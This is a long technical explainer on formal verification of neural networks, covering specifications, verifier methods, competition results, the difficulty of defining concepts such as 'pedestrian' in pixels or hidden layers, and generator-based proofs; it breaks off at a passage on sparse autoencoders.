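# Formal verification of neural networks in human concepts: why learned representations seldom serve as a formal language

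## What must a formal verifier be told?

Formal verification means proving, usually by machine, that a program obeys a stated rule on every input the rule covers. Testing checks only the inputs someone tries. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces formal verification to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a short routine always stops and returns the factorial of its input.

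Turing could prove this because "factorial" has a mathematical definition. Many tasks that people now give neural networks have none. Albarghouthi's examples are recognising cats in an image and translating English into Hindi. Nobody can define correct performance of such tasks mathematically, which is why people train networks on examples. Researchers therefore settle for proving narrower properties, such as "If a pedestrian is in front of the car, the car brakes." They must state even these in symbols with exact meanings for the proving program. An engineer can usually define "brakes" in terms of the network's output, but "a pedestrian is in front of the car" is much harder to turn into symbols, and most rules that people care about contain some phrase like it.

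### A network, a rule and a proof

A neural network is a function from one list of numbers to another, computed in layers. Each layer computes several weighted sums of the numbers it receives and adds a constant to each. It then applies a simple function to each result, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

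A specification is a precise statement of what the network must do. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual form, with a condition Φ on the input and a condition Ψ on the output. The network N satisfies the specification if, for every input x, Φ(x) implies Ψ(N(x)). The input region is the set of inputs that satisfy Φ. A verifier is a program that tries to prove the implication for the whole region or find a counterexample, an input in the region whose output violates Ψ.

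A toy braking controller shows all of this at work. It has two inputs, the car's speed v and the distance d to the nearest obstacle, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It computes

```
h1 = max(0, v - d)
h2 = max(0, d - v)
y  = h1 - h2
```

and y sets the brakes, with larger values braking harder. The rule is that a fast car close to an obstacle must brake at half strength or more: if v ≥ 0.8 and d ≤ 0.3, then y ≥ 0.5.

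We can prove the rule by passing the input ranges through the network one step at a time. Speed lies between 0.8 and 1, and distance between 0 and 0.3, so v − d lies between 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 1. The ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so h1 also lies between 0.5 and 1. Since d − v lies between −1 and −0.5, it is always negative, and h2 is exactly 0. Then y = h1 − h2 lies between 0.5 and 1, and the rule holds for all of the infinitely many speeds and distances in the region. If the engineer relaxes the input condition to d ≤ 0.4, the rule becomes false. One counterexample is v = 0.8 and d = 0.4, which gives y = 0.4.

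If a camera replaces the controller's speedometer and distance sensor, the input condition has to be written in terms of pixels. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 30,000 brightness values. The output condition y ≥ 0.5 still applies, and the method of pushing ranges through the layers still works in principle. But the input condition "v ≥ 0.8 and d ≤ 0.3" no longer refers to anything the verifier has access to, because neither v nor d is among the 30,000 numbers. To give the verifier a statement to prove, the engineer would need a formula over brightness values that is true of the images showing a close obstacle and false of the rest. A range for any one pixel doesn't help, since a pixel can be dark because a lorry fills that part of the view or because it is night. A single still image also may not determine the speed at all.

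### How verifiers search for a proof

The braking proof uses bound propagation, which computes limits on each layer's output from limits on its input. This is fast, but the limits can be too loose. Suppose the same network had the output s = h1 + h2, and we wanted to prove that s never exceeds 1 when v and d are between 0 and 1. This is true, because s is the gap between v and d. But bound propagation gives a limit of 1 for h1 and 1 for h2, and therefore 2 for s, so the proof fails. It treats h1 and h2 separately and does not account for the fact that they are never both positive.

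Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If v ≥ d, then h2 is 0 and s is at most 1; if v < d, then h1 is 0 and s is again at most 1. One of the two cases always holds, so s never exceeds 1. Verifiers automate this splitting with a method called branch and bound. As Ren and colleagues describe it, the program first computes the margin by which the loose bounds satisfy the output condition. If the margin is positive, the proof is finished. If it is negative, the program picks a ReLU, splits the problem by whether that ReLU's input is negative, and tries again on both halves, which usually gives tighter bounds. The number of cases can double with every split, so much research aims to reduce how many the program visits. Ren and colleagues skip several levels of the tree of cases at a time, which cut the average running time by 17 to 30 percent on 500 image-classification problems.

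The other main approach is constraint solving. The program writes every weighted sum and every ReLU as a constraint, adds the input condition and the negation of the output condition, and uses a solver to look for numbers that satisfy all of them. Any solution is a counterexample, and if no solution exists, the specification holds.

A sound verifier never reports a false specification as proved. A complete verifier always reaches a verdict of true or false if it has enough time. Interval bounds without splitting are sound but incomplete, as the example of s showed. The French tool PyRAT is sound in its bounds and complete for ReLU networks, according to its entry in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

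Complete verifiers can take a long time to run. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built a set of test problems by encoding 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of logical clauses can all be true at once, as small ReLU networks. Each network has a counterexample exactly when the clauses can all be true. Since 3-SAT is NP-complete, no known method settles every such network quickly.

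### How large a network current tools can handle

The best evidence on scale comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition that has run since 2020. Each instance has a network, a specification and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns ten points, and a wrong answer loses 150. Eight teams submitted tools in 2025. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools and 3,373 instances in the main track. α,β-CROWN won in both years. It combines bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. In 2026 it settled 3,164 instances, about 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Second place went to Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak produced in two months with an AI coding tool.

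The overall rate hides large differences between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Weights in the network | Input numbers | Instances | α,β-CROWN: proofs | α,β-CROWN: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
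| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| VGG-16 photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

VGG-16 is the largest network in the table, but the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of its 18 specifications let only a single pixel change. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller but were far harder for the winner to verify, partly because transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than plain ReLU networks.

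Soundness is also less certain in practice than the definition suggests. For most instances nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, one tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 instances, while no other tool reported more than 123. The benchmark's designers had already removed most of the images for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT may be right about all 200 instances, but the competition has little way to check.

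Two benchmarks in the 2026 edition are meant to catch such errors: Manino's 3-SAT networks and a set with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Across the main track, α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer, NeuralSAT gave 94, and Agate, an early-stage tool, gave 955. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, and Agate's developer partly attributes its poor result to a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples.

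Some researchers give up strict soundness to handle larger models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks next-word predictions of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, in very small neighbourhoods of an input. Its guarantees depend on a safety multiplier chosen by experiment. A multiplier of 2.0 left no unsound results among the 450 cases tested on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but it lowered the share of GPT-2 cases certified at one radius from 54 to 40 percent. This is good evidence for the method, but a proof would also have to cover cases outside the sample.

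### The property that needs no concept

Nearly all the image benchmarks in the table ask about one property, local robustness. Take an image x0 and a small number ε. The network is locally robust at x0 if every image x whose pixels each differ from those of x0 by at most ε gets the same label as x0. In the notation of Ren and colleagues:

```
Φ:  |x_j - x0_j| ≤ ε   for every pixel j
Ψ:  N(x)_k > N(x)_i    for every label i other than k
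```

where k is the label that the network itself gives to x0. Interest in the property grew out of the discovery that changes too small for a person to notice can flip the decision of an accurate classifier. Albarghouthi calls it the most-studied correctness property and gives two reasons, the notorious fragility of networks and the generic nature of the property.

The second reason matters more here. Φ consists of ranges on single pixels, which a verifier handles easily, and anyone can write it down for any image without knowing what the image shows. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) class robustness as a geometric property, one that doesn't depend on what the data mean. The 45 specifications in the traffic-sign benchmark come from nine images of German road signs, each with five values of ε. None of them defines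 a sign, and the formulas would have the same form if the photographs showed other objects.

The definition is general because it requires little. A proof covers only the near-copies of one image. And since k is whatever label the network assigns, a network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and keeps doing so under every small change, is locally robust at that image. Researchers can add a check against human labels, which lowers the share of images that pass. One CIFAR-10 classifier in the 2026 competition labels 83.5 percent of its test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could certify the correct label on 66 percent when each pixel may change by up to two of its 255 brightness steps.

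ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, is the opposite case. It is a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five inputs: the distance between the aircraft, angles and speeds. Every input is a physical quantity with a unit, so the system's designers could state what they wanted in terms of those quantities. Property 3, as Cordeiro and colleagues report it, is that the network will not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. "Directly ahead" becomes a narrow range of angles around zero, and "moving towards" becomes a range of headings. The output condition compares the network's scores for the five possible advisories.

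People want rules like these, and the tools can check them. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance. All three found the same 47 specifications to be false, so the networks break their designers' rules in many places. ACAS Xu is in effect the braking controller before it lost its sensors, and its rules can be written because of its five inputs.

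### The language of the query

A verifier takes its instructions from two files. One holds the network, in a common exchange format called ONNX. The other holds the specification, in a query language called VNN-LIB. In the syntax of version 2.0, the rule for the braking controller comes out roughly as follows (without the line that gives the version number):

```
(declare-network brake
  (declare-input  X real [2])
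  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.8))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.3))
(assert (< Y[0] 0.5))
```

The last line is the opposite of what the engineer wants because a query describes a counterexample. If no input satisfies all five assertions, the rule holds. The words "speed" and "distance" no longer appear, so nothing in the query records that X[0] is a speed. The engineer knows that from the wiring of the car.

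The competition used Version 1.0 for years, and Cordeiro and colleagues described its faults in detail in 2025. A query could refer to only one network and could not mention hidden neurons. It had no compact notation for a whole image, so a robustness condition that takes one line of mathematics took a couple of thousand lines to write. Version 1.0 also had no official grammar and no definition of what a query means. ONNX was hardly better, since its documentation explains the convolution operator, a basic part of most image networks, in a single sentence. Finally, a query could not refer to a dataset. This is related to a deeper problem, which is that a specification should cover only the inputs a network will receive in use, and nobody has a precise definition of those inputs for most tasks.

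Matthew Daggitt of the University of Western Australia announced version 2.0 of VNN-LIB on the field's mailing list, *vnn-list*, in December 2025. The paper with its theory, *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), followed in May 2026. It supplies a formal grammar, a system of number types and an exact meaning for every query, all checked for consistency in a proof assistant. A query can now declare several networks, or two copies of the same one. Two copies are needed, for instance, to express monotonicity, the requirement that raising an input never lowers the output, because it compares two runs of the network.

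The types address rounding, a less obvious problem. Computers run networks in rounded arithmetic, but many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, so a proof about the ideal network can fail for the one running in the car. In version 2.0, the type `real`, used in the query above, explicitly allows the verifier to assume exact arithmetic, so readers know that the result may depend on that assumption. By July 2026, every benchmark in the competition's main track already had a version 2.0 specification.

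For rules about pedestrians, the most promising addition is the command `declare-hidden`, which lets a query constrain the numbers inside a hidden layer. One of those numbers might track pedestrians, even though no pixel does, but the query must refer to it by position, as in Z[0,5] ≥ 0.5, and someone has to know what position 5 stands for. Every assertion in the language is still built from comparisons between arithmetic expressions over such positions, joined by "and" and "or".

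Higher-level languages built on VNN-LIB do allow names. Cordeiro and colleagues show a specification, written in one such language called Vehicle, with a predicate `validImage` that is true when every pixel lies between 0 and 1. An engineer could declare a predicate `containsPedestrian` in the same way, but would also have to write its definition.

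## Why can a stop sign not be defined in pixels?

An engineer who declares a predicate `containsStopSign` has to define it in terms of numbers the verifier can access. *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* (Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid, 2022) identifies three obstacles to doing this for an ordinary object detector, a network that draws labelled boxes around the things in an image. The inputs are brightness values rather than symbols, the final outputs cover only a few concepts because people have to label training examples for each one, and the numbers in the hidden layers are hard to interpret.

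One of Schwalbe and colleagues' rules, that heads and limbs belong to a person, illustrates the shortage of outputs. A pedestrian detector has an output for "person" but usually none for "arm", since someone would have had to mark the arms in the training images. A network that drives a car directly may output only a steering angle. Even an output with the right name can't define the predicate in the rules that matter most. If `containsStopSign` meant that the network's stop-sign output is high, then the rule "if there is a stop sign, the network's stop-sign output is high" would hold for every network, including one that misses every sign. The definition has to be independent of the network's output, and the obvious candidate is a definition in terms of pixels.

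### Would a definition make learning unnecessary?

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that pixels don't work as a formal language either. Their example is a car that must slow down as soon as a stop sign appears ahead. A formula for this rule would have to capture the position, shape and orientation of every possible stop sign at the level of pixels. Such a formula could itself be used to detect stop signs, so there would be no need to train a network. Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues (2020), in *CAMUS*, had argued much the same about pedestrians, since a method that could identify their number and positions in any image without mistakes would already solve the problem.

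This is a convincing argument that engineers don't have the formula, since they train detectors because they can't write good ones by hand. But it doesn't follow that no formula exists. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 brightness levels per colour channel, is one of 256^30,000 possible arrays, a number with about 72,000 digits. Because that number is finite, if people could settle which arrays show a stop sign, a list of those arrays would be a correct definition, even though nobody could write it down. They might not be able to settle it, because a sign can be faded, half hidden by a branch or printed on a T-shirt.

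Shorter formulas also exist. A trained ReLU detector consists of weighted sums and comparisons, and Xie and colleagues' tool rewrites networks as logical constraints. So it is not hard to get a pixel-level formula for "stop sign" that is right most of the time, but nobody has one whose correctness can be checked without labelled examples. Xie and colleagues accept this and put a second trained network into the specification.

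The argument also assumes that anyone who has a definition can use it to classify images. "This is a photograph of some scene that contains a stop sign" is a definition, but testing an image against it means searching through all possible scenes. Engineers could have a definition like that and still need to train a detector.

A proof does not need a complete definition of a stop sign. Local robustness, for example, considers only near-copies of one labelled photograph. These are all stop signs, so a proof about them is valid for those images. A formula that is too broad causes more trouble. "Some patch of the image is red" covers nearly every stop sign, but it also requires the car to brake for red lorries, so any sensible controller will violate the rule.

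Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018) write in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* that it is "very hard, if not impossible" to formally specify a task that mimics human perception. That seems about right, though "very hard" is probably more accurate than "impossible".

### Signs that move and images that mean nothing

Even if every stop sign looked exactly alike, in every light and from every angle, the formula would be awkward, because a query refers to pixels by their position. A sign that fills 20 by 20 pixels can sit in 81 × 81 = 6,561 places in a 100 by 100 image. If its width can be anything from 10 to 50 pixels, there are 212,421 placements, and a direct formula needs a clause for each of them, joined by "or". Cordeiro and colleagues note that every added "or" greatly increases the computation needed for verification. A given pixel of a camera image can show sky in one frame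 and a sign in the next. The aircraft networks of ACAS Xu don't have this problem, since the same input always holds the distance to the intruder.

Excluding meaningless inputs is also awkward, even when the input is a simple yes or no. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input that engineers encode as 0 or 1. Restricting the verifier to those two values requires an "or" condition (the input is 0 or it is 1), so the usual practice is to allow every value between 0 and 1, including meaningless ones such as 0.97.

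The problem is far worse for images. Nearly every array of brightness values looks like static on an untuned television. Researchers call the arrays that a camera might produce in use "in-distribution", but these lack a precise definition. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the common workaround is to verify small regions around the training images. This keeps the inputs meaningful but leaves out every new scene.

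Xie and colleagues show what happens when a specification has no such restriction. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits in images of 14 by 14 pixels, then used a verifier called Marabou to check whether a network is always confident when it reports a particular digit. Marabou found counterexamples, but these were often random noise, and Xie and colleagues couldn't identify a single one that looked close to the dataset. The counterexamples are mathematically valid, but they give an engineer little reason to expect trouble with digits that people write. A proof over all arrays would cover realistic images too, but a rule that must also hold on noise will often fail there, and that failure doesn't show whether the rule holds on real images.

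### Which rules need a concept?

Not every rule that people want runs into these difficulties. Seshia and colleagues collected the properties that researchers had specified for neural networks and sorted them by meaning into ten overlapping kinds:

| Kind of property | Example | Terms the formula needs |
|---|---|---|
| System-level | A moving car keeps a minimum distance from every object | Positions in the world |
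| Input-output robustness | Small changes to the pixels leave the label unchanged | Pixel values |
| Input-output relation | If the input satisfies P, the output satisfies Q | Whatever P and Q mention |
| Semantic invariance | A car detector gives the same answer when the car moves within the image | Objects in the image |
| Monotonicity | A higher income never turns a loan approval into a refusal | A named input |
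| Fairness | A sensitive attribute does not influence the decision | A named input, often probabilities |
| Distributional assumption | Inputs come from the distribution used in training | A probability distribution over inputs |
| Coverage | A set of tests triggers certain conditions | Neurons or other internal conditions |
| Temporal | A network with memory obeys a rule over a sequence of steps | States over time |
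| Learning algorithm | The training program has no errors | Program code |

They also sorted properties by how many runs of the system are needed to check for a violation. A single run can violate the distance rule, but checking semantic invariance, global robustness or monotonicity requires comparing two runs.

Robustness needs no concept, and in a loan application "income" is simply one of the inputs. Semantic invariance does need the concept of a car. The distance rule is the interesting case, because the system that has to obey it sees the world through a camera and a network, and yet the rule has an exact statement. In the notation of Seshia and colleagues, where G means "at all times":

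```
G [ AV moving  ⇒  dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ ]
```

Here x_AV and x_env are the positions of the car and of another object, and Δ is the minimum distance. The formula contains no image, but proving it requires knowing what the camera will show when the car is in a given position. Seshia and colleagues therefore proposed describing scenes by meaningful features, such as cars, pedestrians and road layout, and adding a "rendering" function R that turns a scene s into an image x = R(s). In 2018 they regarded such work as only just emerging.

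### Proofs about scenes instead of images

Most later attempts to get past the pixels use some form of this idea. The verifier no longer quantifies over images. It quantifies over the parameters that generate them, with a generating function g that plays the part of R:

```
over images:  for every x,  if containsPedestrian(x)  then brakes(N(x))
over scenes:  for every s,  if pedestrians(s) ≥ 1     then brakes(N(g(s)))
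```

In the version over scenes, the number of pedestrians is an entry in the list s, so nobody has to find pedestrians among the pixels. This version also excludes noise, as long as g never produces it.

CAMUS, the proposal of Girard-Satabin and colleagues, takes g from the simulators that carmakers already use for training and testing. It splits the driving network into a perception part p and a reasoning part r. The perception part should recover the scene's parameters from the image, up to some tolerance ε:

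```
for every s:  ‖ s − p(g(s)) ‖ ≤ ε
```

Once engineers have proved this, they can check r separately against the traffic law of each country, because r works on a short list of meaningful numbers. They can also have p output only the parameters that matter, such as where the pedestrians are, and leave out the scenery.

The experiment was much smaller than the proposal. A Python script drew black-and-white images of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 or 7 by 7 pixels in which each white pixel was an obstacle. A network had to report "change direction" whenever an obstacle lay in the bottom half. The solver z3 proved that the network always does this, taking 0.04 seconds for the smallest images, 30 seconds for the middle size and 434 seconds for the largest. Within the one-hour limit, CVC4 completed the proof for the two smaller sizes, and two other solvers completed it for none.

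Girard-Satabin and colleagues count 19,650 possible images at the largest size, few enough to run through the network one by one. More importantly, an "obstacle" in these images is simply a white pixel. They wrote the rule directly over the pixels and left encoding a simulator to future work. So the experiment shows that solvers can handle a small network together with a global rule, but it doesn't test whether a simulator can define a word like "pedestrian".

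### Generators that a verifier can handle

Putting a real simulator into a proof is hard because it is a large graphics program. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the simulator with a neural network that imitates it. Their controller steers a small aircraft along a runway using a camera on the wing. The safety rules are easy to state using p, the distance from the centreline, and θ, the error in heading. But the controller receives 128 pixels, and describing those directly would require someone to "define all images in pixel space that look like a runway".

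Katz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on 10,000 flight simulator images, each labelled with its p and θ. In a GAN, a generator is trained to produce images that a second network, trained alongside it, cannot distinguish from the training images. The inputs to this generator are p, θ and two latent variables, z1 and z2, which account for other differences between images taken at the same p and θ. Its 128 outputs become the controller's 128 inputs, so the verifier analyzes a single network that maps four numbers to a steering command.

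Two of the four inputs, p and θ, have exact meanings because the training data included their values. The other two, z1 and z2, have no assigned meaning, though Katz and colleagues intended them to capture how far along the runway the aircraft is, which determines whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

They divided the range of p and θ into 16,384 cells. In each cell, a verifier bounded the steering angles that the controller could output for any values of z1 and z2 between −0.8 and 0.8. The equations of motion then gave the cells that the aircraft could reach next. By repeating these two steps, they proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts there with a reasonably small heading error. For starting points within 10 metres of the centreline and 10 degrees of the right heading, the set of reachable positions shrinks to a small region near the centre within 16 seconds.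 For starting points near the edge with the nose pointing outwards, the analysis was inconclusive.

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a different generator, a variational autoencoder. An encoder E compresses each image into a few numbers, and a decoder D rebuilds the image from them. They trained it on greyscale images of 80 by 64 pixels from the driving simulator CARLA, with eight latent variables. Joining the decoder to the controller F gives the network that they verify:

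```
H(z) = F(D(z))
```

Parameshwaran and Wang assign meanings to regions of the eight-dimensional space. The eight variables themselves have no names such as "curve" or "lane marking". To define a region, they collect the images that go with a range of steering values, encode them, and slightly enlarge the smallest convex shape that contains the encodings. The region for positive steering values stands for "images that call for a right turn". They wrote five specifications, such as "for every z in the right-turn region, H(z) ≥ 0", and checked them with α,β-CROWN. All five held for two controllers, NvidiaNet and ResNet18, and each proof took under a second.

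They then trained new autoencoders on images with altered brightness or added blur, and some proofs failed. NvidiaNet's steering no longer stayed between 0.1 and 0.4 in the region for that range when brightness varied by 20 percent either way. ResNet18 did not fail until the variation reached 50 percent, when it also failed the right-turn rule.

The speed is impressive, but the definition of "right turn" is weaker than it seems. Parameshwaran and Wang describe the labels as actions recorded from the simulator's autopilot, yet their formula for collecting the images uses the controller's own output, F(x). Under that formula, the rule requires the controller to act throughout a region as it already does on the images that define the region. This is a useful consistency check, but a controller that confidently misread some type of bend could pass it.

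### Giving the latent variables a meaning

Later work has mostly tried to control what z1 and z2 stood for in the runway study. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) removes the latent variables and generates one image for each physical state. This eliminates spurious variation from the proof, but also real variation, such as the difference between what a camera sees from the same spot at noon and at dusk. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) splits the scene into meaningful parts, moves each part geometrically and computes bounds on every pixel of the recomposed image. Its tests used CartPole, Pendulum and Acrobot, simple simulated control tasks whose scenes are much easier to split into parts than a street.

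*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) keeps the latent variables but makes each one a physical quantity with a known range, such as the lighting. During training, the generator receives the true value of each quantity along with the image. The physical state enters at the generator's first layer and determines where things appear, while the latent variables only rescale and shift the picture near the end. A proof over a range of latent values then covers a range of conditions that an engineer can name.

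Their main test is emergency braking in CARLA. A car must stop short of an obstacle, using its true speed and a distance that a network estimates from a 32 by 32 pixel image. The starting conditions cover distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, divided into a grid of 10,000 cells. Feiyang Cai, Chuchu Fan and Stanley Bak had introduced the benchmark in 2025 with a GAN as the generator, and left more than a third of the greyscale version unresolved.

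| Generator | Verification by | Proved safe | Falsified | Unresolved | GPU-hours | Similarity to unseen frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | Cai, Fan and Bak | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 | 0.449 |
| Greyscale GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 | 0.449 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 | 0.823 |

The number of falsified cells is high mostly because of the physical limit on the car's braking. With the benchmark's constants, the car can decelerate at no more than 7.93 metres per second squared, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from top speed. In roughly 31 percent of the grid, no controller could stop the car in time.

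The last column, a standard measure of structural similarity where 1 means identical, is more worrying. The only complete result in the table is for the GAN's images, and Akinwande and colleagues observe that the GANs reproduce the driving scene's average brightness but lose its structure. Their own generator is much more faithful, but its proofs are incomplete, mainly because the program had not yet reached 1,822 of the unresolved cells. The proofs are also for a simpler perception network than the one in the original colour benchmark.

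### What the proofs leave out

All these proofs are about the images that the generator can produce. To carry them over to a real camera, one more statement would have to be true:

```
for every state s and every real image x taken in s,
there is a z in the allowed range with g(s, z) = x
```

Nobody has proved this for any of the generators above, because the statement refers to the set of real images, which the generators were meant to avoid having to define. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), no established method exists for modelling the range of real-world images that a system might encounter. Parameshwaran and Wang assume that the controller reacts almost identically to an image and to its reconstruction, and aim for a difference of about one percent, but they can measure that difference only on images they have. Akinwande and colleagues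 state that no formal guarantee relates their generator to the camera it replaces.

Researchers can estimate a generator's coverage. For each of their training images, Katz and colleagues computed the distance to the nearest image that the generator could produce. This check showed that a second generator, which they had trained differently, had learned to draw only the stretches of runway between the dashes of the centreline. With that generator, a verifier could have returned a valid proof that left out every view of a dash, and nothing in the proof would have indicated the omission.

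Katz and colleagues suggest that future work combine generated images with small pixel changes, which would extend a proof to every real image within some margin of a generated one. The size of the margin would still come from a sample, and that sample is artificial. Katz and colleagues drew their images from a flight simulator, and the two driving studies used CARLA, so even a generator that matched its training images perfectly would only be as good as the simulator. Girard-Satabin and colleagues say a simulator's images must look like the real world and cover sufficiently diverse situations. For a rule about pedestrians, diversity depends on which figures the simulator's designers chose to model. If they modelled nobody in a wheelchair, the proved rule doesn't cover wheelchair users.

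## Why can a network's hidden layers seldom be used as a formal language?

A simulator supplies names such as "pedestrian" from outside the network, but the network's own hidden layers might supply them instead. If a network detects stop signs reliably, its hidden layers must compute numbers that differ between images with a sign and images without one. VNN-LIB 2.0 already lets a query refer to those numbers, so an engineer could in principle define `containsStopSign` as a condition on a hidden layer, without referring to pixels.

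To serve as a formal language, a hidden layer would need a fixed set of symbols, a definite condition under which each one is true, and rules for combining them. The symbols would have to keep their meanings when engineers retrain the network, and the set would have to include every concept used in the rules being verified.

The five inputs of ACAS Xu meet all these demands. "Directly ahead" is a range of angles, and a query can combine it with other ranges using "and" and "or". Each input means the same thing in all 45 networks, and the designers could state their rules without needing a sixth input. But people chose what these inputs stand for, which they don't do for the neurons of a hidden layer.

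### Reading a concept out of a layer

The usual way to tie a word to a hidden layer is a linear readout. Engineers first freeze the trained network, so that its weights no longer change. They run labelled images through it, some with a stop sign and some without, and record the list of activations h that one layer computes for each image. Then they fit a list of weights w and a threshold t, so that the weighted sum w·h is at least t for the images with a sign and below t for the others. The predicate is

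```
containsStopSign(x):   w·h(x) ≥ t
```

Suppose the layer has two neurons. Two photographs with a sign give the activations (3, 1) and (2, 0), and two without give (1, 2) and (0, 1). With the weights w = (1, −1), the weighted sum is 2 for both photographs with a sign and −1 for both without, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. The line h1 − h2 = 0.5 divides the plane of possible activations into two half-spaces. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, the boundary is a flat surface instead of a line.

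Verifiers handle such a condition easily. In VNN-LIB it is a single assertion, roughly `(assert (>= (- Z[0,0] Z[0,1]) 0.5))`. According to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a verifier can solve a problem exactly when the network and the conditions on its inputs and outputs are all piecewise linear. Adding a linear readout to a ReLU network keeps it piecewise linear.

Two methods from 2018 made readouts popular in computer vision. Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi's Net2Vec learns a weighted combination of a layer's filters that picks out a concept. It showed that most concepts need several filters, so a single "wheel" filter would usually capture only part of the information. Been Kim and colleagues' TCAV fits a readout that separates examples of a concept, such as stripes, from random images. It then measures the share of zebra pictures for which moving the activations slightly in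 the direction of "stripes" raises the network's score for "zebra". Both methods were meant to help people understand networks, and they prove nothing about inputs outside the sample.

A readout has an exact truth condition, but it may differ from the word's. In the example above, any threshold between −1 and 2 fits all four photographs. A fifth photograph with activations (2, 1) has a weighted sum of 1, so the readout classifies it as containing a stop sign with a threshold of 0.5 but not 1.5. More examples narrow the choice, but they only constrain the boundary near the examples. The half-space is unbounded and includes activations that no photograph has ever produced, which a verifier will also search unless the query excludes them.

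### Three concepts in two numbers

It would be simpler if each concept had its own neuron. Many researchers gave up on this idea because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image network Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept corresponds to a direction and the directions can overlap. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied superposition in small models in 2022.

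Suppose a layer has only two numbers (taken before the ReLU, so they can be negative) and has to represent three concepts: stop sign, horse and umbrella. Three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles, but they can be spread evenly, 120 degrees apart:

```
sign     = ( 1,    0   )
horse    = (-0.5,  0.87)
umbrella = (-0.5, -0.87)
```

The inner product of any two of these is −0.5. If the layer's activation is the sum of the directions of everything in the picture, and each readout is the inner product of one direction with that activation, the results are as follows:

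| In the picture | Activation | Sign readout | Horse readout | Umbrella readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sign | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sign and horse | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Sign, horse and umbrella | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.25 gives the right answer in the first three rows but fails in the last, because a rider with an umbrella passing a stop sign produces the same activation as an empty road. A more complex readout wouldn't help, since the layer's two numbers are the same in both cases.

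Even with only two concepts, one can cancel the other's signal if that signal is weak. If a branch hides most of a sign, so that the sign contributes only 0.4 of its direction, a horse next to it at full strength subtracts 0.5 from the sign readout, leaving 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1.

This arrangement may still work well for the network, because training reduces the average error and few photographs contain all three things. But a verifier has to account for every case, so a combination that occurs once in a million photographs is enough to make the proof fail.

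Real layers have far more dimensions. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have an inner product with a magnitude of about 0.03. With a hundred other concepts present, errors of that size usually add up to about 0.3, because many of them cancel. If they all had the same sign, they would add up to about 3, which is three times the signal. A verifier has to rule out that larger error, even though ordinary test images mostly produce errors of about 0.3.

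### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice?

Sparse autoencoders are the best-known attempt to undo this packing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite each activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*:

```
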